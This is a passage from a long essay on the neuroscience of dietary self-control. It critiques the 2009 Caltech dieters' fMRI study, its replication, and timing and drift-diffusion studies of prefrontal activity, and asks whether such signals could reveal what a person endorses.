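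With only 15 self-controllers, the replication could have missed a real difference in dlPFC activity. Chen, He and colleagues (2018) used a similar rating task with 41 female students and found that stronger self-control was associated with more dlPFC activity (*Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*). But this activity need not come from resisting an impulse. *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* attributes it mainly to comparing options.

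### Choosing where to look

A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, which measured 3 millimetres on each side in the replication. To test a hypothesis about a region, researchers can average all its voxels or pick one voxel per person. Hare and colleagues took the second approach and used each person's peak voxel, the one in the region with the strongest response of the relevant kind. Scholz and colleagues tried both, with different results:

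| Test in the replication | Each person's peak voxel | Average over the region |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity rises with goal value | Yes | Largely, but the effect is much smaller |
| vmPFC activity reflects health in self-controllers | Yes (p = .046) | Not significant |
| dlPFC is more active in successful than in failed self-control | Yes, in both groups | No |
| White matter is more active in successful than in failed self-control | Yes, in both groups | Not reported |

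White matter consists mostly of the fibres that connect neurons, and there is no reason to expect it to be more active when someone refuses ice cream. Scholz and colleagues included it as a check, and the peak-voxel method still produced the supposed signature of self-control there.

The method can produce an effect from noise because it uses the same data twice. The researchers pick each person's peak voxel by finding the largest difference between successful and failed trials. They then test whether the difference at that voxel is greater than zero, which it nearly always will be. If a region contained 100 voxels of independent random noise, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest would be about 2.5 on average. Selecting only the highest voxel in each brain would therefore produce a consistent "effect" across people.

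This problem is most serious for the dlPFC, where the researchers chose voxels using the same difference they then tested. Their procedure for health in the vmPFC was better, because they chose voxels by how well activity followed goal value and then tested a different relationship. But the two relationships overlap, since health contributes to the goal values of people who base their choices on health.

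Averaging can also hide a signal that only a few voxels in a region carry. The averaged results therefore show only that any effect of health in the self-controllers' vmPFC is too small, or too localised, for a study with 15 self-controllers to detect reliably in the region as a whole.

### Health ratings and endorsement

In the press release, Camerer says the researchers learned about self-control by "watching the brain resist temptation directly". But they didn't ask participants how tempted they felt or whether they were resisting anything. Scholz and colleagues suggest that self-controllers may see less value in tempting foods to begin with.

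None of the three measurements in the task corresponds neatly to wanting, liking or endorsement. A taste rating is a forecast of liking, made before eating. Goal value reflects whatever drives the choice, so a craving, a considered judgement and a wish to impress the researcher could all raise or lower it. A health rating is a belief about a food, and someone can be sure that ice cream is unhealthy and still fully endorse her desire for it.

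The weight on health comes closer to endorsement than the rating does, because it reflects how much a person lets health influence her. But a large weight has several possible causes. A participant might endorse her diet. She might dread illness and wish she could enjoy a dessert without thinking about it, in which case she disowns the influence of health on her choices. Or she might want the researchers to approve of her. The Neurocritic suspects that this affected women in particular, since they face more pressure to diet and made up 14 of the 19 self-controllers but only 6 of the 18 non-self-controllers. Scholz and colleagues found that gender did not explain the relationship between health, choice and vmPFC activity in their data, but this doesn't rule out a wish to please, since men can have it too.

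The weight a dieter gives to health can also be lower than the weight she thinks it should have. Watson distinguished the considerations that move a person from those by which she judges what to do. The experimenters calculated the weights from participants' choices, so the weights describe only what moved them. They do not show whether a dieter judges that health should count for more.

### The dieters who chose junk food

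A non-self-controller might have endorsed her diet and still chosen chocolate for its taste. If so, her vmPFC activity at the moment of choice would have reflected taste but not health, even though she thought health should guide her choice. This would be evidence that endorsement isn't part of the ordinary value signal, at least when the person isn't acting on it.

We can draw this conclusion from the 2009 experiment only if we know that the non-self-controllers endorsed dieting, and the accounts of who took part conflict. According to the paper, the researchers recruited self-reported dieters. According to the supplement, as quoted by The Neurocritic, they recruited both people who were dieting to lose or maintain weight and people who were not currently monitoring their diet. Yet the original team told Scholz and colleagues that all the participants had been dieting, and had either lost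 weight in the past month or kept off weight lost earlier. If the supplement is right, some of the 18 non-self-controllers may not have been dieting.

The replication is more informative here because all 80 participants said they were dieting to lose or maintain weight. Its 65 non-self-controllers therefore had a stated goal that they ignored in most of their choices, and their vmPFC activity showed no significant effect of health.

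But saying that one is on a diet is weak evidence of endorsement. Only 6 of the 80 had recently lost weight or kept it off, as the original team had required, and Scholz and colleagues note that people's reports of dieting have little relation to what they eat. Even a committed dieter might have seen nothing wrong with one snack in a laboratory, particularly after three hours without food. She would then have endorsed her choice when she made it, and there would have been no conflict for the scan to detect.

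A further difficulty is that the peak-voxel method examined only the spot in each person's vmPFC where activity best followed her choices. If she chose by taste, health was unlikely to have much effect on activity there. If another part of her vmPFC had followed what she endorsed, it would have matched her choices poorly and the researchers would have passed over it. The averaged analysis could have included that part but might have diluted its signal. The study found no vmPFC signal that non-self-controllers endorsed dieting, but the analysis was unlikely to detect such a signal even if it existed.

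Cosme and colleagues provide some evidence from people whose goals are clearer. They enrolled only volunteers who said they were ready to change their eating habits. These volunteers bid an average of 96 cents for healthy snacks and 66 cents for unhealthy ones. Activity in the vmPFC was higher when bids were higher, but healthy snacks as a group did not produce more of it than unhealthy ones. If the vmPFC gave extra value to anything a person endorses, they should have. However, the researchers averaged activity across the whole region, so they could have missed a small difference. And since everyone in the study wanted to eat better, we can't tell whether the greater dlPFC response to healthy snacks came from that goal or would occur in anyone.

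The original finding was that the dlPFC was more active when people did what a dieter should. This difference is more likely to reflect how effectively their judgement controlled their choice, or simply what they chose, than endorsement. An akratic dieter judges that she should refuse the ice cream both when she refuses it and when she gives in, so a signal of her judgement should be present on both kinds of trial.

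To look for endorsement with this task, a researcher would have to ask participants about it. For each food, they could say whether it would be better, all things considered, to eat it now, and whether they would prefer not to want it. The researcher could then compare people who made the same choices. Suppose two women both have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so that ice cream is worth 1.2 to each of them, but one is content to eat it and the other thinks she should refuse. Their goal values are equal, so a signal that only follows choice should be the same in both. A difference elsewhere in the brain, or in voxels the researcher had not picked for following choice, would be a much better candidate for endorsement than anything in the 2009 data.

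## When health enters the choice

A dieter who chose chocolate in the scanner may have cared about her health but not thought of it in the second or two before she answered. If so, the small weight on health that the researchers calculated from her choices partly reflects what came to mind, and is a weaker measure of how much her diet mattered to her. Antonio Rangel's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) followed up the dieters' study with three relevant experiments. The researchers told people to think about health in one, paid them to lose weight in another, and measured how late health entered their decisions in the third.

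### Telling people to consider health

In 2011, Todd Hare, Jonathan Malmaud and Rangel scanned the brains of 33 people who were not on a diet. Participants saw 180 foods, one at a time, and had up to three seconds to say whether they wanted to eat each one after the experiment. Before every ten foods, the researchers told them to consider the food's healthiness, its taste, or whatever came naturally to mind, but always to choose what they really preferred. The researchers later picked one of each participant's answers at random, and if it was a yes, the participant had to eat that food.

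Caltech's *Think Healthy, Eat Healthy* reports that after the health instruction, people turned down more unhealthy foods, accepted more foods that were healthy but not tasty, and rejected food more often overall. The taste instruction made no difference, presumably because people think about taste anyway. Some participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped for healthy choices, and refusing a chocolate bar is an easy way to please them. But anyone who accepted an unappetising vegetable risked having to eat it, so a wish to please is a less convincing explanation for those choices.

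The vmPFC also responded more to healthiness after the health instruction. As in 2009, this follows largely from the choices. But the 2009 study sorted people by their choices, while here the same person chose under each instruction, in random order, so the instruction very likely caused the difference.

The 2011 scans also weaken one of the 2009 conclusions. The original team had found no sign that the dlPFC represented how healthy a food was. This time they found an area of the dlPFC that followed health ratings, and its activity became more closely coupled with activity in the vmPFC when people chose.

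None of these participants was dieting, and the instruction gave them no new facts about food. So thinking about health can give it more influence over someone's choices without changing what she endorses.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of prompt. In *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices* (2016), people chose more healthily when researchers drew their attention to either the healthiness or the taste of healthy food. *From attributes to value* (2025) tested colour-coded food labels and predicted that they would raise vmPFC activity throughout. When people said what they would pay, red labels raised this activity but green and yellow labels did not. The 2011 experiment measured how closely vmPFC activity followed health ratings, not its average level, so the two results don't contradict each other.

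### Two stages within a second

fMRI is too slow to show when health starts to matter within a single decision. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp, can follow changes over thousandths of a second, though it locates their sources only roughly. Harris, Hare and Rangel, in *Temporally Dissociable Mechanisms of Self-Control* (2013), used it to look for two ways in which self-control might work. The brain might dampen its response to tempting food before evaluating it, or it might change the value it assigns.

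The researchers analysed data from 28 people who each came in for two EEG sessions, about three weeks apart on average. In both sessions, participants rated 200 foods for taste and health and then decided three times whether to eat each one. At the start of the second session, the researchers weighed them and promised $100 if they lost 0.25% of their body weight over the next week or so. Choices depended almost entirely on taste in the first session, but on both taste and health in the second.

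The earliest difference appeared 150 to 200 milliseconds after the picture, when the visual areas at the back of the brain produce a negative voltage called the N1, which grows with attention. In the second session, the N1 was smallest when people went on to exercise self-control, larger when the food posed no conflict between taste and health, and largest when they gave in. The first session showed no such pattern. Harris and colleagues think that successful participants were damping their response to food pictures in general, in case the next one was tempting.

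Signals related to the food's value appeared later, from about 400 milliseconds. After about 450 milliseconds, health ratings had a larger effect on the EEG in the second session than in the first, at sensors similar to those that tracked value. Taste's effect on the EEG barely changed, although taste influenced people's choices less in the second session. So a signal can continue to reflect how good something tastes while the person relies less on taste to choose.

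The evidence for the later stage is weaker. Everyone did the paid session second, because the researchers worried that the incentive might have lasting effects. Practice may therefore have contributed to the change in the effect of health, though the session order doesn't affect the N1 comparison, which they made within a single session. They also found no influence from the dlPFC on the vmPFC between 450 and 650 milliseconds until they split that period in two, in an analysis they call exploratory. *Understanding Lifestyle Dissonance* (Berg, Krause and colleagues, 2026), a review meant to help doctors talk to patients, describes both stages without these caveats.

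The payment also means that the weight a participant gives health need not reflect what she endorses. She could give health more weight for a week because she wanted $100, without changing her opinion of her fondness for crisps.

### Reading a decision from the hand

In many models of choice, known as evidence-accumulation models, the brain adds up noisy evidence for each option until the total reaches a threshold. An attribute can contribute only while the brain is representing it, so it matters when health enters the choice.

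Suppose a dieter has a taste weight of 0.4 and a health weight of 0.6, and rates ice cream +2 for taste and −2 for health. With both attributes in play, its value is:

(0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × −2) = −0.4

She should refuse it. But suppose she starts to process taste after half a second and health only after a full second. Ignoring noise, taste alone raises her total by 0.8 per second for half a second, to 0.4. Once health enters, the total falls by 0.4 per second, passing zero two seconds after she first saw the ice cream. If she answers as soon as the total reaches 0.3 in either direction, she says yes after 0.875 seconds, before health has had any effect. With the same weights but a threshold of 0.6, she says no after 3.5 seconds.

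Sullivan, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), in *Dietary self-control is related to the speed with which attributes of healthfulness*, tested whether health enters a choice late. They had 28 hungry students rate 160 foods and read a short passage on healthy eating, which the researchers hoped would make self-control more common. The students then made 280 choices between pairs of foods. In 240 of these, they moved a cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two pictures at the top left and top right. The pictures appeared only once the cursor was moving, so that students would decide while moving it.

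*The dynamics of self-control* (2019) states this method's assumption that the hand's path continuously reflects the decision. Suppose the student sees a brownie on the left and an apple on the right, and finds the brownie tastier and the apple healthier. If taste affects her first, her hand should drift left and then bend right as health begins to count. One path proves little, because a hand can drift for many reasons, but 240 paths allow a statistical estimate.

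Sullivan and colleagues divided each movement into 101 equally spaced time points and measured the direction of travel at each, from −45 degrees (straight towards the left food) to +45 (straight towards the right). For each student and each time point t, they fitted this equation across her choices:

Angle(t) = a(t) + b(t) × (taste on right − taste on left) + c(t) × (health on right − health on left)

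Here b(t) measures how strongly taste influences the direction of her hand at that moment, c(t) does the same for health, and a(t) is any general tendency to veer to one side. An attribute's onset is the first time point from which its coefficient stays significantly above zero until the end. The table gives the onsets for the whole group and for the halves with more and less self-control. Self-control was measured by how often students chose the healthier food when the other was tastier.

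| Students | Onset of taste | Onset of health |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 67 |
| More self-control | 60 | 67 |
| Less self-control | 56 | 85 |

Taste came first, and the gap was much larger among students with less self-control. For 32% of the students, health never had a significant effect on the hand at all. Among the rest, health came about 9 time points later than taste on average, which Sullivan and colleagues convert to 195 milliseconds. (Nine per cent of the average response time they report, 1,814 milliseconds, would be nearer 165.)

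The influence of the foods' value on the path grew gradually, which suggests that students were still deciding as they moved. If they had decided beforehand, the influence should have appeared as a sudden jump, and the path would reveal nothing about timing. Students also made much the same choices when they used a keyboard. The onsets are better for comparing attributes than for timing events in the brain, since a hand takes time to respond.

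Other researchers have also found that taste enters the decision before health. In *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference*, taste became significant after 899 milliseconds on average and health after 1,044. Neuroscience News' *When Taste and Healthfulness Compete, Taste Has a Hidden Advantage* describes another study, by Nicolette Sullivan and Scott Huettel, in which health again took longer to enter the decisions of 79 young adults.

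### Late onset or low weight

Sullivan and colleagues claim that the lag explains 13% to 39% of the differences in self-control between people. The 39% figure comes from an analysis of all 28 students. For students whose hand movements never responded to health, the researchers set the onset just after the end of the movement. Without these students, the figure was 29%.

The lower figure comes from their attempt to deal with a serious confound. Suppose taste and health begin to affect a student at the same time, but she cares twice as much about taste. The effect of taste will stand out from the noise sooner, so it will appear to start earlier. She will also tend to choose the tastier food. The low weight she gives to health would then explain both the apparent lag and her poor self-control, without any difference in timing.

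To correct for this, the researchers found when each attribute reached 10%, 20% and so on of its own final effect, and extrapolated back to zero, so that an attribute with a small final effect was at no disadvantage. This lag explained 13% of the differences in self-control, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059).

In a further analysis, the lag no longer predicted self-control once the researchers accounted for how much taste or health influenced the student's final choices. They think the lag affects self-control through this influence, because an attribute that enters late has less time to add to the total. But the same result would appear if having little influence made an attribute seem to enter late. The researchers also note that they can't separate how quickly students process health from how difficult it is to process.

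The two explanations have different implications for endorsement. Suppose two dieters each take two seconds to choose. For the first, health enters the choice after one second with a weight of 0.8. For the second, it enters after 0.4 seconds with a weight of 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the time remaining shows that health contributes the same amount per point of its rating in both cases, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.5 × 1.6. A weight calculated only from their choices would therefore be the same for both, even though the first dieter cares more about health and thinks of it later.

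Response times can help tell them apart. Health should have no influence on the first dieter's quickest choices and a strong influence on her slowest, but it should have some influence on nearly all of the second dieter's choices. In 2020 Silvia Maier and colleagues fitted a model that estimates each attribute's onset and weight separately. They drew on experiments that manipulated attention and brain activity, and concluded that onset and weight can change independently. So one of the mouse-tracking researchers was right to treat speed as distinct from preference in a 2014 Medical Xpress press release, even though their study couldn't fully separate the two.

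### A value at one moment

Suppose a researcher could read the dieter's running total as she decides about ice cream. It would be +0.2 after 1.5 seconds and −0.2 after 2.5 seconds. Both readings would be accurate, but the researcher couldn't tell from either one whether health had entered the total yet. If he told her to think about health first, the total might reach −0.2 much sooner.

The later reading may be the one she endorses, since she has had longer to think, provided the delay only lets in something she already cares about. But extra time may not have this effect. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that a waiting period might help people choose healthily, yet when Rangel's laboratory gave people longer to decide in a different experiment, the extra time didn't change what determined their choices. The evidence from response times is also mixed. Successful self-control took about 0.14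 seconds longer than failure in *Developmental Changes in Food Perception and Preference*, but failures were slower in Harris and colleagues' data.

A verdict may also fade once the prompt that produced it is gone. *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* proposes that the dlPFC can temporarily shift attention towards a goal, and that people's preferences are more likely to stay changed if the vmPFC's value signals change too. The setting matters too. In *The Presence of Real Food Usurps Hypothetical Health Value Judgment* (2016), people whose vmPFC gave more weight to health when they viewed pictures of food in the scanner later took a larger share of healthy food from a buffet. But overweight participants ate less healthily there than lean participants whose vmPFC gave health the same weight, so the scanner measurement did not fully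 predict what people would do in front of real food.

These results fit the hypothesis that endorsement is the ordinary value signal applied to different content. The value of the ice cream changes when health comes to mind, and the experiments give no reason to propose a second signal for what the dieter endorses on reflection. But no one in the three experiments was asked to think about themselves or their desires, so applying the result to endorsement means extrapolating from how people value foods to how they evaluate themselves and their desires.

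The experiments are weaker evidence that deliberation creates the verdict. The total that builds up over two seconds may determine only a choice about one snack, based on a verdict the person already holds. The dieter could have decided months ago that she doesn't want to be governed by her sweet tooth, and health could enter her choice late because she needs an extra fifth of a second to remember that decision. The participants in the EEG and mouse-tracking experiments had also rated every food for health before they chose, so at least some of what arrived late was already in memory. In the accumulation model, too, the weights exist before the choice begins, and Sullivan and colleagues say they can be interpreted as the person's "true preferences". To show that an endorsement is constructed, a researcher would have to study a verdict that the person had not already reached, and see whether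 it depends on what the person considers first.

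## Testing whether prefrontal activity means self-control

The dlPFC is the usual candidate for where a person's considered goals overrule her desires. Hare and colleagues proposed in 2009 that it does this by adjusting the value signal in the vmPFC. If so, dlPFC activity might show when a dieter's judgement is controlling her choice, which would help researchers detect endorsement. Scholz and colleagues did not find extra dlPFC activity during self-control in the main comparison of their replication. However, the food studies described below did find more dlPFC activity when people chose healthily without being told what to focus on.

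Evidence from people with brain damage gives some support to the idea that the dlPFC is involved in control. Glascher and colleagues (2012) compared the locations of lesions in 344 people with their scores on a battery of tests. One prefrontal network, which included the dlPFC, was associated with stopping a response, monitoring conflict and switching between tasks. A different prefrontal network was associated with value-based decisions.

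But a region involved in control may also do other things, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is exercising control. Inferring a mental process from activity in a region is called reverse inference, and its strength depends on how often the region is active without that process. Suppose the dlPFC is active on 80% of the trials where a dieter controls herself and on 60% of the trials where she doesn't, and that the two kinds of trial are equally common. Seeing it active then raises the probability that she controlled herself only from 50% to 57%, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57.

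The dlPFC might be more active when she refuses ice cream for at least three other reasons. She may find the decision difficult, and the dlPFC may be involved in comparing the options. The dlPFC may carry a value signal of its own. Or it may register the burden of mental effort.

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013), in *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, found some evidence for an effort signal. They examined the dlPFC region from the dieters' study in two small experiments unrelated to food. In one, people with more activity there during a demanding task were more likely to avoid that task later. In the other, more activity predicted a weaker response in the striatum to being paid for such a task. Kool and colleagues interpret this as evidence that self-control is itself costly, and they found that students who avoided mental effort also scored lower on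 self-control. Still, the overlap means that activity in the dieters' region could reflect how demanding a choice is, whichever option the person picks.

### The drift diffusion model

Cendri Hutcherson and Anita Tusche present the most developed alternative to the control account in *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice* (2022). They argue that dlPFC activity reflects the process of reaching a decision once the brain has valued the options. They used a drift diffusion model, a common type of evidence-accumulation model, to predict when this activity should be high.

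Suppose a dieter is choosing between a brownie and an apple. The model first takes the difference between the foods on each attribute, multiplies it by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. The sum is called the drift, v:

v = taste weight × (brownie's taste − apple's taste) + health weight × (brownie's health − apple's health) + C

C is a constant that allows for a general bias towards one option. The drift, v, is how quickly the evidence tends to move towards the brownie, or towards the apple if v is negative.

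The running total of evidence, E, starts at zero. At each moment, the model adds the drift and some random noise:

E(now) = E(a moment ago) + v + noise

She chooses the brownie if E reaches an upper threshold, +B, and the apple if it reaches a lower one, −B. Her response time is the time E takes to reach either threshold, plus a constant for seeing the picture and moving her finger. Because of the noise, she will sometimes choose the option with the lower weighted value, especially when the two values are close.

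Finally, the model predicts how much neural activity the decision should produce:

Predicted activity = Σ|E|

This means adding up the size of E at every moment until she decides, ignoring its sign, so evidence for the apple counts as much as evidence for the brownie. A slow decision usually produces a larger total than a quick one because there are more moments to add up.

### Why healthy choices could produce more activity

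Nothing in this model inhibits a desire or adjusts a weight, yet it predicts that someone who cares mostly about taste will show more activity when she chooses healthily. To see why, suppose she has a taste weight of 0.05 and a health weight of 0.02, which are among the values Hutcherson and Tusche used in their simulations. She faces two choices a hundred times each:

- The brownie is one point tastier than the apple and two points less healthy, so v = 0.05 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.01.
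- A sweetened yoghurt is three points tastier than a plain one and one point less healthy, so v = 0.05 × 3 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.13.

When C is zero, she takes the less healthy food with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2vB/s²)), where s is the standard deviation of the noise over one second. Hutcherson and Tusche's simulations used a threshold of 0.15 and noise of 0.1. If the drift is a rate per second, she takes the brownie 57 times out of 100 and the sweetened yoghurt 98 times.

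The brownie and the apple have nearly equal weighted values, so choosing between them takes 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 seconds for the yoghurts. Predicted activity is also higher, at about 112 arbitrary units compared with 61. Of her 45 healthy choices, 43 are apples and so come from the slow decision. Most of her 155 unhealthy choices come from the quick one.

If she swaps the two weights, the brownie decision becomes fairly easy (v = −0.08) and the yoghurt decision becomes close (v = 0.01). Her unhealthy choices now come mostly from the close decision, and the pattern reverses. The table gives average activity to the nearest ten units.

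| Her weights | Healthy choices | Their average activity | Unhealthy choices | Their average activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste 0.05, health 0.02 | 43 apples, 2 plain yoghurts | 110 | 57 brownies, 98 sweetened yoghurts | 80 |
| Taste 0.02, health 0.05 | 92 apples, 43 plain yoghurts | 90 | 8 brownies, 57 sweetened yoghurts | 110 |

The difference comes entirely from which decisions end in a healthy choice. Within either pair of foods, the model predicts the same average activity whichever one she takes, even when she takes the plain yoghurt against a strong preference for the sweetened one. In that case, noise has to carry E to the less likely threshold, and it usually does so quickly or not at all. The averages are equal in Hutcherson and Tusche's version because the two thresholds are equally far from the starting point and any bias is part of the drift.

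Their own simulations, which covered 49 combinations of taste and health differences, match the example. When one food was tastier and the other healthier, healthy choices produced more activity only if taste had the larger weight. When the same food was both tastier and healthier, healthy choices produced less activity whatever the weights, because people choose the worse food mainly when the two are nearly tied.

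This suggests a sharper test than comparing all healthy choices with all unhealthy ones. A researcher could compare the two only in decisions whose weighted values were equally close. If the dlPFC were still more active when people chose healthily, this model couldn't explain the difference, and the control account would gain support.

### Focusing on health or on other people

Hutcherson and Tusche tested a different prediction. If someone who usually follows her tastes is told to focus on health, she should give health more weight and find healthy choices easier. The extra dlPFC activity that normally accompanies her healthy choices should then shrink or reverse. They thought the control account predicted the opposite, because pursuing a health goal against one's usual preferences should require more control.

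They reanalysed three existing sets of brain scans. In the first, 50 men chose either $50 each for themselves and an anonymous partner, or a proposal that gave one of them more and the other the same or less. In the second, 49 people made similar choices under three instructions: to respond naturally, to think about what was ethical, or to think about their partner's feelings. The third combined three food studies, in which a total of 113 people responded naturally or focused on taste or health. One of these was the 2011 study of 33 people described in the last section.

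To avoid choosing a dlPFC region that favoured their own model, Hutcherson and Tusche used an automated analysis of the imaging literature to find the part of the left dlPFC most associated with the term "inhibitory control". Activity there was similar to the model's trial-by-trial predictions in all three datasets. The table shows how activity differed between generous and selfish choices, or between healthy and unhealthy ones, when the two considerations conflicted.

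| Dataset | Instruction | Activity for generous or healthy choices | Change from natural choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, 50 people | None | Higher (p = .04) | – |
| Money, 49 people | Respond naturally | Higher (p = .04) | – |
| | Focus on ethics | Lower, but not significantly | p = .003 |
| | Focus on partner | Lower, but not significantly | p = .01 |
| Food, 113 people | Respond naturally | Higher (p = .02) | – |
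| | Focus on taste | Higher, but not significantly | Not reported |
| | Focus on health | Lower, but not significantly | p = .01 |

The instructions changed how people chose. In the food studies, for example, the average health weight rose from 0.0005 when people responded naturally to 0.0042 when they focused on health, while the taste weight fell from 0.0058 to 0.0027. As the model predicted, the extra activity for healthy choices disappeared.

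Differences between people gave further support. In the first dataset, people who gave more weight to their partner's money relative to their own showed less extra dlPFC activity when they were generous (r = −0.31). Similarly, people in the food studies who gave more weight to health showed less extra dlPFC activity when they made healthy choices (r = −0.28). In the second dataset, the correlation for generosity was close to zero, perhaps because the researchers had adjusted the offers to make everyone generous about 30% of the time.

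These results would make dlPFC activity a misleading measure of endorsement. A woman who is wholeheartedly committed to her diet may give health so much weight that she refuses ice cream easily. Her dlPFC could then be less active than that of a woman who has never cared about her diet but is choosing between two options she values almost equally.

### The reviewers' reservations

The journal published its reviewers' comments alongside the paper. In their first letter, the reviewers called the strength of the imaging evidence "moderate at best" and noted that about half of the critical tests were borderline significant. They also objected that Hutcherson and Tusche had chosen the dlPFC region because its activity followed their model, then used the same region to test that model. Hutcherson and Tusche responded by switching to a region based on the literature. They also added two of the three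 food samples, which strengthened some of the results. Adding data after seeing borderline results can make chance findings look more reliable, though Hutcherson and Tusche report that the samples didn't differ significantly. The three datasets are also not fully independent, because 36 people took part in both the second and the third.

One reviewer still wanted to see a dataset in which the dlPFC was significantly more active for selfish or unhealthy choices. The differences in the dlPFC shrank as predicted but never fully reversed. In an appendix, Hutcherson and Tusche report significant reversals in two other regions, in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, when people focused on their partner. But they had found these regions by looking for activity that followed their model, and they warn that this makes the results partly circular. When they tested the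 region from the 2009 dieters' study instead, the instructions' overall effect on food choices was not significant (p = .099), although the drop from natural to health-focused choices was borderline (p = .05).

Another concern was that the dlPFC might respond when people disobey the experimenter. Someone who chooses chocolate after being told to focus on health might notice that she isn't doing as asked. Hutcherson and Tusche reply that this would not explain why the instructions mattered only when taste and health conflicted. The correlation with health weights is a better answer, because it also appears when people respond naturally and have no instruction to disobey.

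A more basic problem is that the model's predictions are hard to distinguish from response time. The activity it predicted had a correlation above 0.95 with response time, and the model generally did not explain dlPFC activity once the researchers accounted for response time. They reply that their main argument doesn't depend on the difference, since either way the dlPFC would reflect how long or difficult a decision is. That is a fair argument against the claim that the region enforces healthy choices. But because attention, memory and doubt may also last longer during slow decisions, the study is much better evidence that dlPFC activity is linked to difficulty than that it reflects accumulation.

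The test may also miss control even if the control account is right. Suppose the dlPFC raises the weight on health as soon as someone reads the instruction and keeps it high for the next ten choices. It would then be about equally active during healthy and unhealthy choices, so comparing them would show little difference. A better test of this version of the account would compare overall dlPFC activity under different instructions. Hutcherson and Tusche originally reported such a comparison, but the reviewers found it ambiguous. One pointed out that an increase due to control could cancel out a decrease due to easier decisions, and the researchers removed the analysis.

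The paper therefore gives a good reason not to treat extra dlPFC activity during a healthy choice as self-control, but it doesn't rule out a role for the dlPFC in control. Hutcherson and Tusche limit their conclusion to one area towards the back of the region, and they suspect that an area further forward does alter the weights.

### Value signals under deliberate regulation

Some of the evidence for this suspicion comes from Hutcherson's earlier work. In *Cognitive Regulation during Decision Making Shifts Behavioral Control* (2012), Hutcherson, Plassmann and colleagues asked people in a scanner to encourage or suppress their cravings while deciding how much to bid for foods. Activity in both the vmPFC and the dlPFC correlated with the foods' value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain has only one value signal.

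According to Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice*, when volunteers tried to suppress a craving, the vmPFC initially appeared to drive their bids. After a couple of seconds, its correlation with the bids disappeared and the dlPFC seemed to drive them instead. When volunteers encouraged a craving, the vmPFC drove the bids and the dlPFC appeared to have no effect.

Daniel Wilson and colleagues, in *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*, add that dlPFC activity in the 2012 experiment was lower overall when people suppressed their cravings, even though it followed their preferences more closely. A region can therefore become less active while carrying more information about a choice, so a researcher who looked only at average activity might conclude that the dlPFC was no longer involved in the decision.

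Researchers can look for this kind of information by decoding, which means training a program to predict something, such as a food's healthiness, from the pattern of activity across many voxels. Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, used this method on some of the scans they later reanalysed. The vmPFC represented taste, health and the other attributes relevant to each choice whatever goal people had, and its representation of overall value didn't change. The dlPFC's representations depended more on people's goals. When people focused on health, the program decoded health from the dlPFC more accurately and taste less accurately, and focusing on taste had the opposite effect.

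This partly conflicts with the 2011 study, in which the vmPFC responded more to health after people were told to consider it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may regulate themselves by first trying to change the vmPFC's value signals, then relying on the dlPFC if that fails. To investigate, they had 50 people rate how much they would like to eat 270 pictured portions of food, then choose among them while responding naturally, focusing on health or suppressing all craving, and then rate the food again. The more someone's dlPFC represented the goal she had been given, the less her liking had changed by the end.

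These studies are the best imaging evidence that part of the dlPFC helps a goal influence choice. They are weaker evidence of endorsement, because participants adopted and dropped each goal on the experimenter's instructions. A participant could focus on health for ten choices without thinking she ought to eat more healthily, and suppress a craving she was happy to have. If the dlPFC signal shifts as readily in her as in someone who endorses the goal, it must track her current task, not her considered view of what to eat.

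Decoding also can't show that the brain uses the information a program finds. The dlPFC might influence the bid, or it might receive a copy of a decision made elsewhere. The timing Caltech describes fits the first possibility, but fMRI is slow, and correlations with bids don't show what caused the bids.

### Disrupting the dlPFC

A more direct way to find out whether the dlPFC affects choices is to interfere with it. Researchers can do this temporarily in healthy people by applying magnetic pulses or weak currents to the scalp. If the dlPFC holds desires in check on behalf of considered goals, disrupting it should make people more impatient, greedier for food and more selfish. Hutcherson and Tusche review several experiments in which the results pointed in different directions:

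- Bernd Figner and colleagues found in 2010 that disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex made people less patient, which fits the control account.
- Mickael Camus and colleagues found in 2009 that disrupting the right dlPFC made people value foods *less*. If the region restrained appetite, they should have valued them more.
- Christian Ruff and colleagues reported in 2013 that disruption reduced cooperative behaviour in tasks like the Ultimatum game, where a player can reject an unfair split and leave both sides with nothing. In the Dictator game, where the recipient has no such power, it made people more generous.

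One way to reconcile Ruff's two findings is that the dlPFC helps people pursue whatever goal the situation calls for. Offering a fair split in the Ultimatum game protects the proposer's own money as well as satisfying a norm, while the most profitable choice in the Dictator game is to keep the money. On this view, disruption would have made people worse at looking after their own interests in both games. Some people would endorse keeping the money and others wouldn't, so even a clear effect on generosity wouldn't show whether the dlPFC served their considered goals.

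The drift diffusion model suggests another explanation. Disruption may lower the threshold, so that people decide on less evidence and their choices move towards 50:50. If the threshold in the earlier example falls by half, the taste-driven dieter takes the plain yoghurt 12 times out of 100 instead of 2, and the health-driven dieter takes the apple 77 times instead of 92. The same disruption makes the first dieter choose the healthier food more often and the second choose it less often, without changing how much either cares about health.

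This could explain why disruption might make mostly patient people less patient and mostly selfish people more generous. It doesn't obviously explain why Camus's participants valued food less. The experiments also targeted different parts of the prefrontal cortex with different methods, so their results may have different explanations.

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by fitting the model to each person's choices and response times with and without stimulation. If the dlPFC helps set weights, disrupting it should lower the weight on health but not change the threshold. If it helps accumulate evidence, disrupting it should change the threshold or the noise and make choices less consistent even when there is no temptation, as when someone chooses between two equally healthy fruits.

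### Looking for a judgement in the dlPFC

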